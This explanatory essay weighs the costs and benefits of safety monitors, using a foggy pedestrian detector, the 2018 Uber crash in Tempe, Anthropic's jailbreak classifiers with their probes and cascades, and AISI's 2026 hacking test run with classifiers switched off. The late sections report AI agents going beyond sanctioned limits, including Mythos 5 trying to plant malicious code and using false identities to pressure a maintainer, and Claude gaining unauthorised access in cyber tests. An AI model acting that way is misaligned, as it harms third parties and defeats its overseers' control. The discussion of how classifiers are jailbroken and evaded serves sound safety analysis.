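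The method also relies on knowing which situation the car is in. When this is uncertain, Herd and colleagues divide the evidence between the possible situations. If a car is 80% sure that it is in fog, a missed person counts as 0.8 of a failure in fog and 0.2 in clear weather. Wrong labels can distort the estimates more. If ten people from clear daytime pictures ended up in the fog group, the estimate for fog would rise from 25% to about 37%.

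Estimates like these would improve decisions about dropping a monitor, because the chance of a fault is usually the least certain part of the calculation. Suppose a second detector takes so much computation that a team would run it only where the main one misses more than half of the people. Going by the overall miss rate of 35%, the team would leave it out. With the separate estimates, the team would run it in fog at dawn and dusk, where the miss rate is probably between 56% and 90%, and switch it off on clear days. If the threshold were 70% instead of half, the 22 cases would be too few to decide, and the team would need more pictures taken in fog.

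Before a high failure rate can justify a monitor, the team also has to know how many of those failures the monitor would catch in the same situation, because fog may impair both the detector and the monitor. The team could use the same method to count the errors that the monitor caught and missed. Those counts would apply only to the version of the model that produced them. After retraining, the results from the 22 foggy cases would apply to a detector that the car no longer uses, so the team would have to run the new one on the same pictures before deciding again.

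## False alarms and disabled emergency braking in the Tempe crash

Danger on the road is much rarer than sepsis in a hospital, so even if a monitor catches nearly every danger, almost all its alarms can be false. Suppose one in a million images from a car's camera shows a real danger, and the monitor catches 99% of dangers and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of safe images. In a million images, it will raise about one true alarm and 1,000 false ones.

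A million images cover about 28 hours of driving, so if the monitor controls the brakes, the car will brake needlessly once every 100 seconds. Catching the last 1% of dangers would hardly change this. To get down to one false alarm for each true one, the monitor would have to flag only one safe image in a million. The same arithmetic applies to any detector of rare events, including filters that wrongly refuse harmless requests to language models.

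Engineers can make the monitor wait for several alarms in a row before it acts. But a shadow that looks like a person in one image will probably look like one in the next, so three consecutive false alarms will probably occur more often than the roughly once in a billion images that independent errors would produce. Waiting also takes time, and a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 4 metres while the monitor waits for two more images.

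By the rule for deciding whether to keep a check, this monitor is worth having only if preventing one accident outweighs about 1,000 needless stops. A team can therefore have a strong reason to weaken a monitor even when it takes almost no compute to run.

An operator who hears 1,000 false alarms for each true one will learn to ignore them. If the team silences the monitor and relies on the operator instead, that person has to stay alert for hours while nothing happens. Uber's self-driving car division relied on its operators this way. Investigators documented the Tempe crash in unusual detail, though one crash can't show how common the practice is.

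### Detected but not recognised

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and experimental driving software, and an operator sat in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table uses data the car recorded.

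| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the software treats as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and then predicts that it will travel along the next lane |
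| 1.5 | 44 | The software finds an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | The software finds a bicycle in the car's path and can no longer steer around it |
| 0.2 | 41 | An alert sounds, and the software plans to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software repeatedly discarded the data it needed to predict her path. It predicted an object's path from the object's classification and earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. Suppose an object is 3 metres to the left of the car's lane and was 4.5 metres away a second ago. At that rate, it will enter the lane in two seconds. Without the earlier position, the software has only the current distance, which doesn't show whether the object is moving toward the lane.

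Uber's engineers also had not programmed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. It could have predicted the victim's path from her movement only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did. Yet operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing this way, and Uber trained them for it.

A consistency rule like those of Kang and colleagues could have flagged the changing classifications as a sign of trouble several seconds before the impact. The usefulness of such a warning depends on how often the software also reclassified harmless objects, and the NTSB gives no figure for this.

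### One second without braking

Uber's software could brake by itself, but it could decelerate the car at no more than 7 metres per second squared. The brakes could reach about 9 on that road. The software also had to apply the brakes gradually, increasing the deceleration by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would require harder or more sudden braking than these limits allowed.

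When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. Suppression saved no computation, because the software had already detected the hazard and went on analysing it.

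Under a second rule, the software then braked as hard as its limits allowed if that could now prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

Together, the two rules left a serious gap, because only the operator could brake hard if the danger was real and persisted. By definition, an emergency already required more braking than the software could use, and waiting a second made a real emergency worse. After the wait, the software could brake hard only if the situation had eased, for example because the person had stepped back or the first estimate was wrong.

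The software did not alert the operator when it began suppressing emergency braking. According to the NTSB's final report, the alert came at the end of the one-second suppression period, 0.2 seconds before impact. This contradicts IEEE Spectrum's article *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, which reported that the alert came when suppression began.

Removing the suppression alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. Under Uber's limits, the braking would have taken up to 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, and only 1.2 seconds were left. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking immediately would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. To stop in time within those limits, the software would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before the impact, when it was still predicting that a bicycle would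 travel along the next lane.

### Volvo's own emergency braking

The car also had a factory-fitted system that could warn a driver of a collision ahead and brake if the driver did nothing. It worked when a person drove, but switched off whenever Uber's software took control. Uber and Volvo had arranged this and gave the NTSB two reasons. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize one command over the other if both systems tried to brake.

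Uber disabled emergency braking for two reasons, neither related to computing cost. The first was false alarms, because a misread radar signal can make an obstacle appear where there is none. A misread signal can also hide a real obstacle. The second was a gap in the design. Unlike a Simplex design, Uber's car had no rule for when the simple system should override the complex one, so Uber prevented conflicts between them by switching off the simple one.

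After the crash, Volvo ran 20 simulations of how its system would have responded, varying Herzberg's speed and direction because the videos did not show her exact movements. The simulated system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 simulations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

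These results probably overstate how well the system works. Volvo ran the simulations itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The system could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at speeds of up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that when the simulated braking began. But in an independent test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation that recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 also either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

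Volvo's simulated braking began only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The main difference at that point was that Volvo's system would have braked immediately, while Uber's waited. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without replacing its full capabilities "removed a layer of safety redundancy". It added that in some respects Uber's software was worse at avoiding collisions than the system it replaced.

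### The operator as a replacement monitor

With Volvo's system off and Uber's braking restricted, the operator was the last safeguard, Transport Topics reported from the NTSB's public meeting. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds.

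The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber's plan could therefore have worked that night if the operator had been watching the road.

But the NTSB cites research showing that the less often an automated system fails, the worse people are at noticing when it does. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that automation "performs remarkably well most of the time and therein lies the problem". This operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software in control.

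The operator was also likely to fail at the same time as the software. A car that has recognised a hazard slows down or swerves, which makes a distracted operator look up. If the software has misjudged the hazard, the car carries on smoothly and the operator gets no cue to check. A human monitor who relies on such cues is therefore not an independent backup.

Uber had made its operators' job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and another to record anything unusual. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet had made recording easier and the company wanted to run more cars. The change also removed a colleague who might have objected to the operator using a phone.

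Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine. More operators had probably broken it, since supervisors usually checked only after someone had reported a problem. Uber should have realized from these cases that its human monitors were often not watching. The NTSB listed Uber's poor oversight and its failure to guard against complacency among the factors that contributed to the crash.

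### The case for holding back the brakes

Uber's fear of needless braking was reasonable. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, 20 metres apart. The front car brakes to a stop for no reason, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The rear car travels 30 metres before it starts to slow, so it hits the front car.

Ordinary cars have false alarms too. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, investigated about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports over reports that their emergency braking activated by mistake. It counted 475 reported incidents, including three crashes that injured eight people. Honda suggested that some customers may not have understood the system's limitations, according to Insurance Journal's *US Upgrades Probe Into Emergency Braking Issues in Certain Honda Vehicles* (2025). A separate investigation covered nearly 3 million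 Hondas, with 47 reports of crashes and 112 of injuries, according to AP's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason*. These figures come from complaints and company reports, so they don't show how many cars were faulty. They also don't include crashes that the systems prevented.

Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while the software was driving, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Some of these collisions may have followed needless braking, but the NTSB does not say how many, and some may have been ordinary traffic accidents.

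Regulation can also encourage companies to make their alarms less sensitive. California requires companies to report each year how often the software or the operator ends automated driving. The NTSB notes the criticism that a company could report fewer cases by raising the threshold at which its software hands back control, which might leave the car driving closer to the limits of safety.

The NTSB accepted that briefly holding back a response "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in an experimental system that is bound to make errors. It objected to doing so with too few other safeguards. An attentive operator or Volvo's emergency braking could have responded during the one-second delay, but Uber had neither on the night of the crash.

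### Other ways to reduce false alarms

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had removed the suppression and allowed the software to brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision. These changes and the other available remedies would have helped in Tempe, some more than others.

A better detector can reduce false alarms and missed dangers at the same time. Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When Uber then ran a newer version on the data from the crash, the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The engineers already knew about this case, so the test shows that they had fixed this failure but is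 little evidence that they had fixed others. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had planned some changes to its system before the crash.

Graded braking reduces the harm from each false alarm. If the front car in the earlier example brakes for only one second and then holds its speed, the gap shrinks from 20 metres to about 9.5 and the cars do not touch. In Tempe, gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared, starting 3.8 seconds before the impact, would have slowed the car to about 24 mph by the time it reached the same place. The car would also have arrived almost a second later, giving Herzberg time to walk more than a metre further. But it would slow down whenever the software was unsure about something near its path, which may happen often in a city.

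Uber also raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up, from 5 to 20 metres per second squared each second. With the new limit and no suppression, the car would have hit Herzberg at roughly 20 to 25 mph instead of 39, even if the software had still recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

A warning to the operator causes no rear-end crashes, so a team can tolerate more false warnings than false braking. But in Tempe, a warning at the start of the suppression would have come too late, because it would have sounded 1.2 seconds before impact and the operator looked up at about 1 second anyway. Volvo's warning, 2.5 seconds before impact, would have been much more useful. Uber also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds, and it put a second person back in each car. These measures warn that the operator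 has stopped monitoring the road before there is any danger on it.

Uber's new maximum speed of 25 mph made every other safeguard more effective. At that speed, a hazard 1.2 seconds away is about 13 metres from the car, and the car can stop in about 11 metres under the new limits. At 43 mph, a hazard 1.2 seconds away was about 22 metres from the car, which was too close for it to stop in time. Driving slowly is a sensible way to test an experimental car, but a car that has to use faster roads can't rely on it, and other vehicles may hit a slow car there from behind.

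Uber also turned Volvo's warning and emergency braking back on for use while its own software was driving. It moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system has priority. The conflict between the two systems was therefore real, but engineers resolved it within nine months.

Uber reported that removing the suppression had not increased false alarms. But it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph, where fewer situations call for hard braking. A person 20 metres ahead is an emergency at 45 mph but not at 25, so falsely detecting a person at that distance could cause needless hard braking only at the higher speed. Uber would have had to count the false alarms again before driving faster.

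## The cost of safety classifiers on language models

Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking and later found a way to run it alongside its own software. The AI company Anthropic had a similar problem with the safety classifiers on its language model, Claude, because they used a lot of computation and refused some harmless requests. Anthropic kept the classifiers but reduced the computation they used, and it published enough figures to show how.

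### The first classifiers

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but people find jailbreaks, ways of wording a request that get around this training. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. With one, someone without a scientific background might get help with every step of making a chemical weapon.

Because nobody can specify a dangerous answer exactly, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wrote a "constitution", a list in plain English of the kinds of content to block and to allow. Anthropic's shorter account of the work, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model then wrote many examples of both kinds of content, and the researchers used them to train two classifiers. One read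 the user's request. The other read Claude's answer as it appeared and could stop it partway, so users did not have to wait for it to check the finished answer.

In a contest with rewards of up to $15,000, 183 people attacked the prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype also refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic. The researchers added more harmless topics to the constitution, adjusted the thresholds and trained the classifiers from a smaller model. These changes cut refusals to about 1.7% for the same range of weapons.

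The best-known results come from a version that covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, of which 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised compute costs by 23.7%. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, they also led to 19 more refusals, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that was not statistically significant. The real increase could be close to zero, but if the estimate is right, a service with a million conversations a day would refuse 3,800 more of them each day. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry, so the classifiers would have affected chemists more than the average user.

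### Paying to read the same text twice

Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% from the prices Anthropic charges for its models. They sampled 1,000 exchanges and counted the tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The average request had 19,323 tokens and the average answer had 607.

Suppose Claude costs $3 per million tokens it reads and $15 per million it writes, and a classifier costs $0.80 per million it reads. The table gives the cost of 1,000 exchanges.

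| Work | Cost |
|---|---|
| Claude reads the requests | $57.97 |
| Claude writes the answers | $9.11 |
| First classifier reads the requests | $15.46 |
| Second classifier reads the answers | $0.49 |

The classifiers add $15.95 to a bill of $67.08, or about 23.8%, which is very close to the published figure. About 97% of the added cost is for reading requests that Claude has to read anyway, so this duplicated work was an obvious place for engineers to save.

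### One classifier for the whole exchange

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, began by looking for weaknesses in the two-classifier design. Each classifier saw only half of the exchange, and some answers look harmless without the question. The attacks that exploited this also made Claude less capable. Its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. But the researchers expected that attackers could find methods that reduced its capabilities less.

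A single classifier replaced the earlier two. It reads the request, then checks the answer against it as Claude writes. Attackers found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often as before. The new classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair because a larger model now checked the answers, but the work continued beyond this version.

### A cheap first stage

The next version put a smaller classifier in front, at about a third of the cost of the main one. The small classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10% of them to the main classifier, which decides whether to refuse. If running the main classifier on an exchange costs 1, the average cost per exchange is

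1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43

Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. Its overhead is less than half that of running the main classifier on everything, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that overhead (0.33 of 0.43).

Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because each one leads only to a second check. The whole system refused 0.036% of traffic, so the main classifier refused only about one in 280 of the exchanges it received. An attack that the first stage misses is more serious because it never reaches the main classifier. If the first stage forwards 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 93%. The researchers therefore set the first stage's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks they had on record.

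Checking a random tenth of exchanges would take even less compute, but it would miss nine attacks in ten. Unlike the unsorted list, a jailbreak may appear only once, so the more compute-intensive check has to run on the exchanges that look suspicious.

The new system cost 5.4 times less than the single classifier. Most of this saving came from a newer model and more efficient software, which together cut the main classifier's cost by a factor of about three. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the simple calculation predicts.

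The first stage accounted for 77% of the cost, so passing fewer exchanges to the second stage could not save much more. Passing on none would only have reduced the cost from 0.43 to 0.33. A large further saving required a much cheaper first stage.

### Probes

As Claude processes each token, it computes many thousands of internal numbers called activations. A probe is a very small classifier that reads them. At each token, it estimates the probability p that the exchange is harmful:

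p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations and W is a list of weights, one for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, b. Training sets the weights and b. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts the total, z, into p, a number between 0 and 1. For example, with activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −1, and b = −0.5, the total is 0.3 and p is 0.57.

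For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, the probe does about 377,000 multiplications and additions per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters does about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The probe needs far fewer because it uses activations the guarded model has already computed, while the classifier has to process the text itself.

A single odd token can produce a high score, so the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4, which counts as harmless. The training data labelled only whole exchanges, and some harmful exchanges begin innocently. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so that training did not penalize the probe for scoring an innocent opening as harmless. The probe was most accurate when they used both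 methods.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that probes could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model it guarded. The newer probe did almost as well as the main classifier on about 7,000 recorded exchanges with attackers, but it flagged more harmless science questions.

In the final system, the probe reads everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the main classifier. The system then combines the two totals:

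final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7, or a probability of about 33%. Combining them worked better than using either alone because their scores agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers. With a first stage that needs almost no compute, each exchange takes about 0.055 times the compute of the main classifier, about an eighth of the earlier 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues also report this reduction.

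Probes save computation, but engineers have to train and test a new one whenever they retrain the model, because a probe's weights fit the activations of one particular model. The same is true of the runway detector's monitor.

### How much better the new system is

Anthropic paid people to attack each version. Cunningham and colleagues counted a vulnerability as serious if an attack got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

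| System | Computation (two classifiers = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

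Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in computation from the second system, which used the most, to the last. Compared with the original pair of classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the overhead at roughly 1% of the guarded model's computation, if the classifiers were applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0. That percentage depends on the guarded model, so the same classifiers would add about 5% to a model that used a fifth as much computation.

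The 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic reports, from 0.38% to 0.05%, is less impressive than it looks because it compares two different measures. The first is an uncertain increase in refusals in 5,000 conversations, and the second is the share of requests flagged during a month of traffic. In the table, which allows a fairer comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The final system also refused more than the two versions before it. Some of the flagged requests may have been dangerous, but real attempts are so rare that most were probably false alarms.

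The vulnerability counts are small. Even if the final system were no more secure than the two-stage cascade, attackers would have found at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about 48% of the time. The evidence that reading the whole exchange improves security is stronger. Attackers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to the three systems that did this, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the original pair. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 20. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the test questions between rounds, which makes the rates harder to compare. Still, the results suggest that the large saving did not make the system much easier to break.

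### Who tested the classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* comes entirely from researchers at Anthropic, who tested the classifiers only on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the classifiers, but they do not report the results of those attacks separately.

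The results against outside attackers are a reason for caution. In the paid contest, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that gets the two-stage cascade to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. Experts outside the contest then found some, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Attackers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, but the contestants had also missed the ones in the cascade, so the final system may still have one.

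In Anthropic's earlier public trial, held in February 2025, persistent attackers eventually beat the first system. The 339 people who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. These attackers had an advantage that criminals would lack, because they got automatic feedback on whether each answer was good enough.

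A good classifier can also fail because of the software around it. During the first contest, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

### Costs at OpenAI and Google

Other developers publish less about overhead. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal model that reads a written safety policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. In some recent launches, this kind of safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computation. If the remaining 84% went to serving users, the overhead was about 19%, not far below Anthropic's first figure.

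OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose what a more expensive model reviews. The review sometimes runs in the background while the user receives the answer. This removes the delay, but the user may read something harmful before the review ends. OpenAI often uses strict policies and a lot of computation at launch, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the actual risks, so the overhead can be highest at the start.

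*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade of a probe and Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini, so a second developer has found them useful in a different domain.

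The study also found that a simple, low-compute probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and the other 899,900 tokens score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Using the highest scores instead would reveal the harmful part, but a long prompt contains many tokens that might score high by accident. One probe that worked this way caught every long attack but wrongly flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

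Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that uses the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. But it missed 42% of the attacks that another language model had disguised, while Flash missed 21%. A team that kept only the probe would save nearly all the computation but have less protection against the most determined attackers.

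### The cost of wrongful refusals

Kramár and colleagues had to decide how bad each kind of error was before setting a threshold. They counted wrongly flagging an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as missing an attack, since attacks are very rare. Wrongly flagging a harmless security question that resembles an attack counted only a twenty-fifth as much as wrongly flagging an ordinary prompt. With these weights, the threshold protects most users from refusals but allows more refusals for security professionals.

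When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it intentionally blocked almost all biology questions because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. It expected this to frustrate legitimate biologists, but it meant that everyone else could use the model. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reported complaints about refusals far outside biology. Anthropic had warned that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

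That figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests. If a session had 20 requests and each had an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, about 1% of sessions would include one. Fable 5's safeguards also cover more subjects. Even so, Anthropic had a low-overhead and fairly precise classifier for one subject and still blocked harmless requests in others.

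A response milder than a refusal can reduce the harm from each false alarm. According to Anthropic's support page, Fable 5 can pass most blocked requests to a less capable model, which answers them. A student with a basic biology question may hardly notice the switch, but a researcher who needs the stronger model still doesn't get its answer.

Users also need to know when a safeguard has weakened an answer, because otherwise they may rely on it instead of going elsewhere. Fable 5 initially had hidden safeguards on requests about developing advanced language models. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible. It also warned that false alarms might increase while it refined the classifiers.

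Refusals can cost more than computation once computation is cheap. Suppose answering a request costs 2 cents and a wrongful refusal costs the user and the company $1 in total. The table uses the published overheads and treats every refusal as wrongful.

| Cost per 1,000 requests | Extra computation | Refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers (23.7% overhead, 0.073% refused) | $4.74 | $0.73 | $5.47 |
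| Probe and classifier (1% overhead, 0.050% refused) | $0.20 | $0.50 | $0.70 |

A team that wanted to save money with the older system should have reduced computation first. With the newer system, preventing half of the refusals would save more than eliminating the classifiers' entire computing cost.

### Overhead as a price that can change

In the rule for deciding whether to keep a check, k is the overhead of running it once. That overhead depends on the check's design and can fall as the design improves. In early 2025, Anthropic's classifiers added a 23.7% overhead, which a developer could have cited as a reason to remove them. Within a year, Anthropic had reduced that overhead by a factor of about 29, without any sign that the classifiers had become less secure. A developer who had removed them would have given up their protection to avoid a mostly temporary overhead.

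Redesigning a check also costs money, and the saving depends on how much the system is used. A company that spends $100 million a year on running a model would save about $22.7 million a year by reducing the overhead from 23.7% to 1%, enough to pay a large team of engineers. A company that spends $100,000 would save $22,700, which is not enough to pay one engineer, so it might do better to wait for someone else to publish a cheaper design.

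A company that rents a language model over the internet usually cannot read its activations, so it cannot add a probe. It can still build a cascade from separate classifiers. If the first classifier used a third as much compute as the main one and passed on 10% of traffic, the cascade would reduce a 23.7% overhead to about 10%. The first classifier would still have to reread every request, so to save much more, the company would need either a first classifier that uses less compute or the model developer's help.

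## Who may switch off a monitor on an AI system

A company that rents a language model usually can't remove the developer's classifiers or add a probe. The developer decides whether the classifiers run, and can let a chosen customer or an outside tester use the model without them. Several tests without classifiers went wrong in 2026, and the organisations involved published accounts of what they had switched off and why.

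### Partial ways to disable a monitor

Developers can weaken a monitor without switching it off for everyone.

| Partial form | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor a random sample | Less computation | Most rare faults go unseen |
| Review afterwards instead of blocking | No delay, and no interruptions from false alarms | Nobody can stop the action in time |
| Exempt trusted users | Fewer refusals of legitimate specialist work | No protection if the account is stolen or the model misbehaves |
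| Switch off for a test | A better measure of what the model can do | No protection during the test |

Monitoring 1% of sessions takes about 1% of the computation needed to monitor all of them, and is enough to measure a common fault. If one session in 100 goes wrong, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 100 cases. Rare faults are much harder to find this way. Anthropic (2026) searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of those runs.

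Reviewing transcripts afterwards delays nobody, but it can come very late. Anthropic's search overlooked some transcripts, and the company did not find a fourth incident, from January, until August. It then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, about 1.9%, for Claude to read. A cascade like this can make a full review practical, as it does for live classifiers.

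Exempting trusted users helps the people whom false alarms affect most, since a security researcher's ordinary requests can look like an attacker's. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers its Mythos 5 model by invitation only, for defensive security work, and ships it without the classifiers in the generally available Fable 5. OpenAI describes a more limited remedy for ordinary users, who can retry a harmless request on a less capable model if the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block it.

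The developer grants an exemption because it trusts the user's intentions, but that trust is little help if the model does something the user never asked for.

### 122 runs without classifiers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was a trusted user of this kind. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The models worked as agents, which carry out many steps on their own, and their task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions that exceeded the exercise's limits.

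| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Evaluators switch classifiers off to find out what a model can do. If a model fails a hacking test with the classifiers on, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacked the skill or a classifier stopped it. The developer needs to know which, because attackers may one day get past the classifiers. Testing with the classifiers off also helps to estimate U, the loss if nothing catches the fault, in the rule for deciding whether to keep a check.

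That is a good reason to switch off the classifiers, but not to do without other safeguards. AISI had no real-time monitor on the runs. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned actions began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Ariane's engineers made a similar mistake when they applied a judgement about one rocket to the next.

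Anthropic later restarted the most serious run from one point in its transcript, using several models. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of its reruns, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026). A tester who had tried only one of the other three might have concluded that the set-up was safe.

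### What the classifiers would have prevented

AISI's figures do not measure how much the classifiers would have prevented. The exercise compared two simulated networks, and the *Incident Report* describes no matching runs with the classifiers on. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI's technical report named five factors that may have contributed, including the disabled safeguards. Another possible cause was a faulty prompt, which in some runs led the agent to believe the exercise had no permitted solution. AISI also had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet.

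AISI would not have needed many matching runs. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs. If the classifiers made no difference, the chance of 13 more runs all passing without an incident would be less than 5%, so 13 clean runs would be fair evidence that the classifiers helped. AISI might have needed more because its runs were not independent, since some agents found and reused material that an earlier agent had left online.

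Even then, a clean result could be misleading, because a classifier that blocks hacking might also block the permitted attack on the simulated network, and an agent that can't begin the exercise has no reason to go beyond it. AISI needed a monitor that would allow the permitted attack and block attacks on anyone else. OpenAI (2026) reports that the agents' instructions identified the networks they were allowed to attack, so part of this task was exactly specified. An ordinary check could have compared each connection's destination with a list of those networks and of approved sites for downloading tools.

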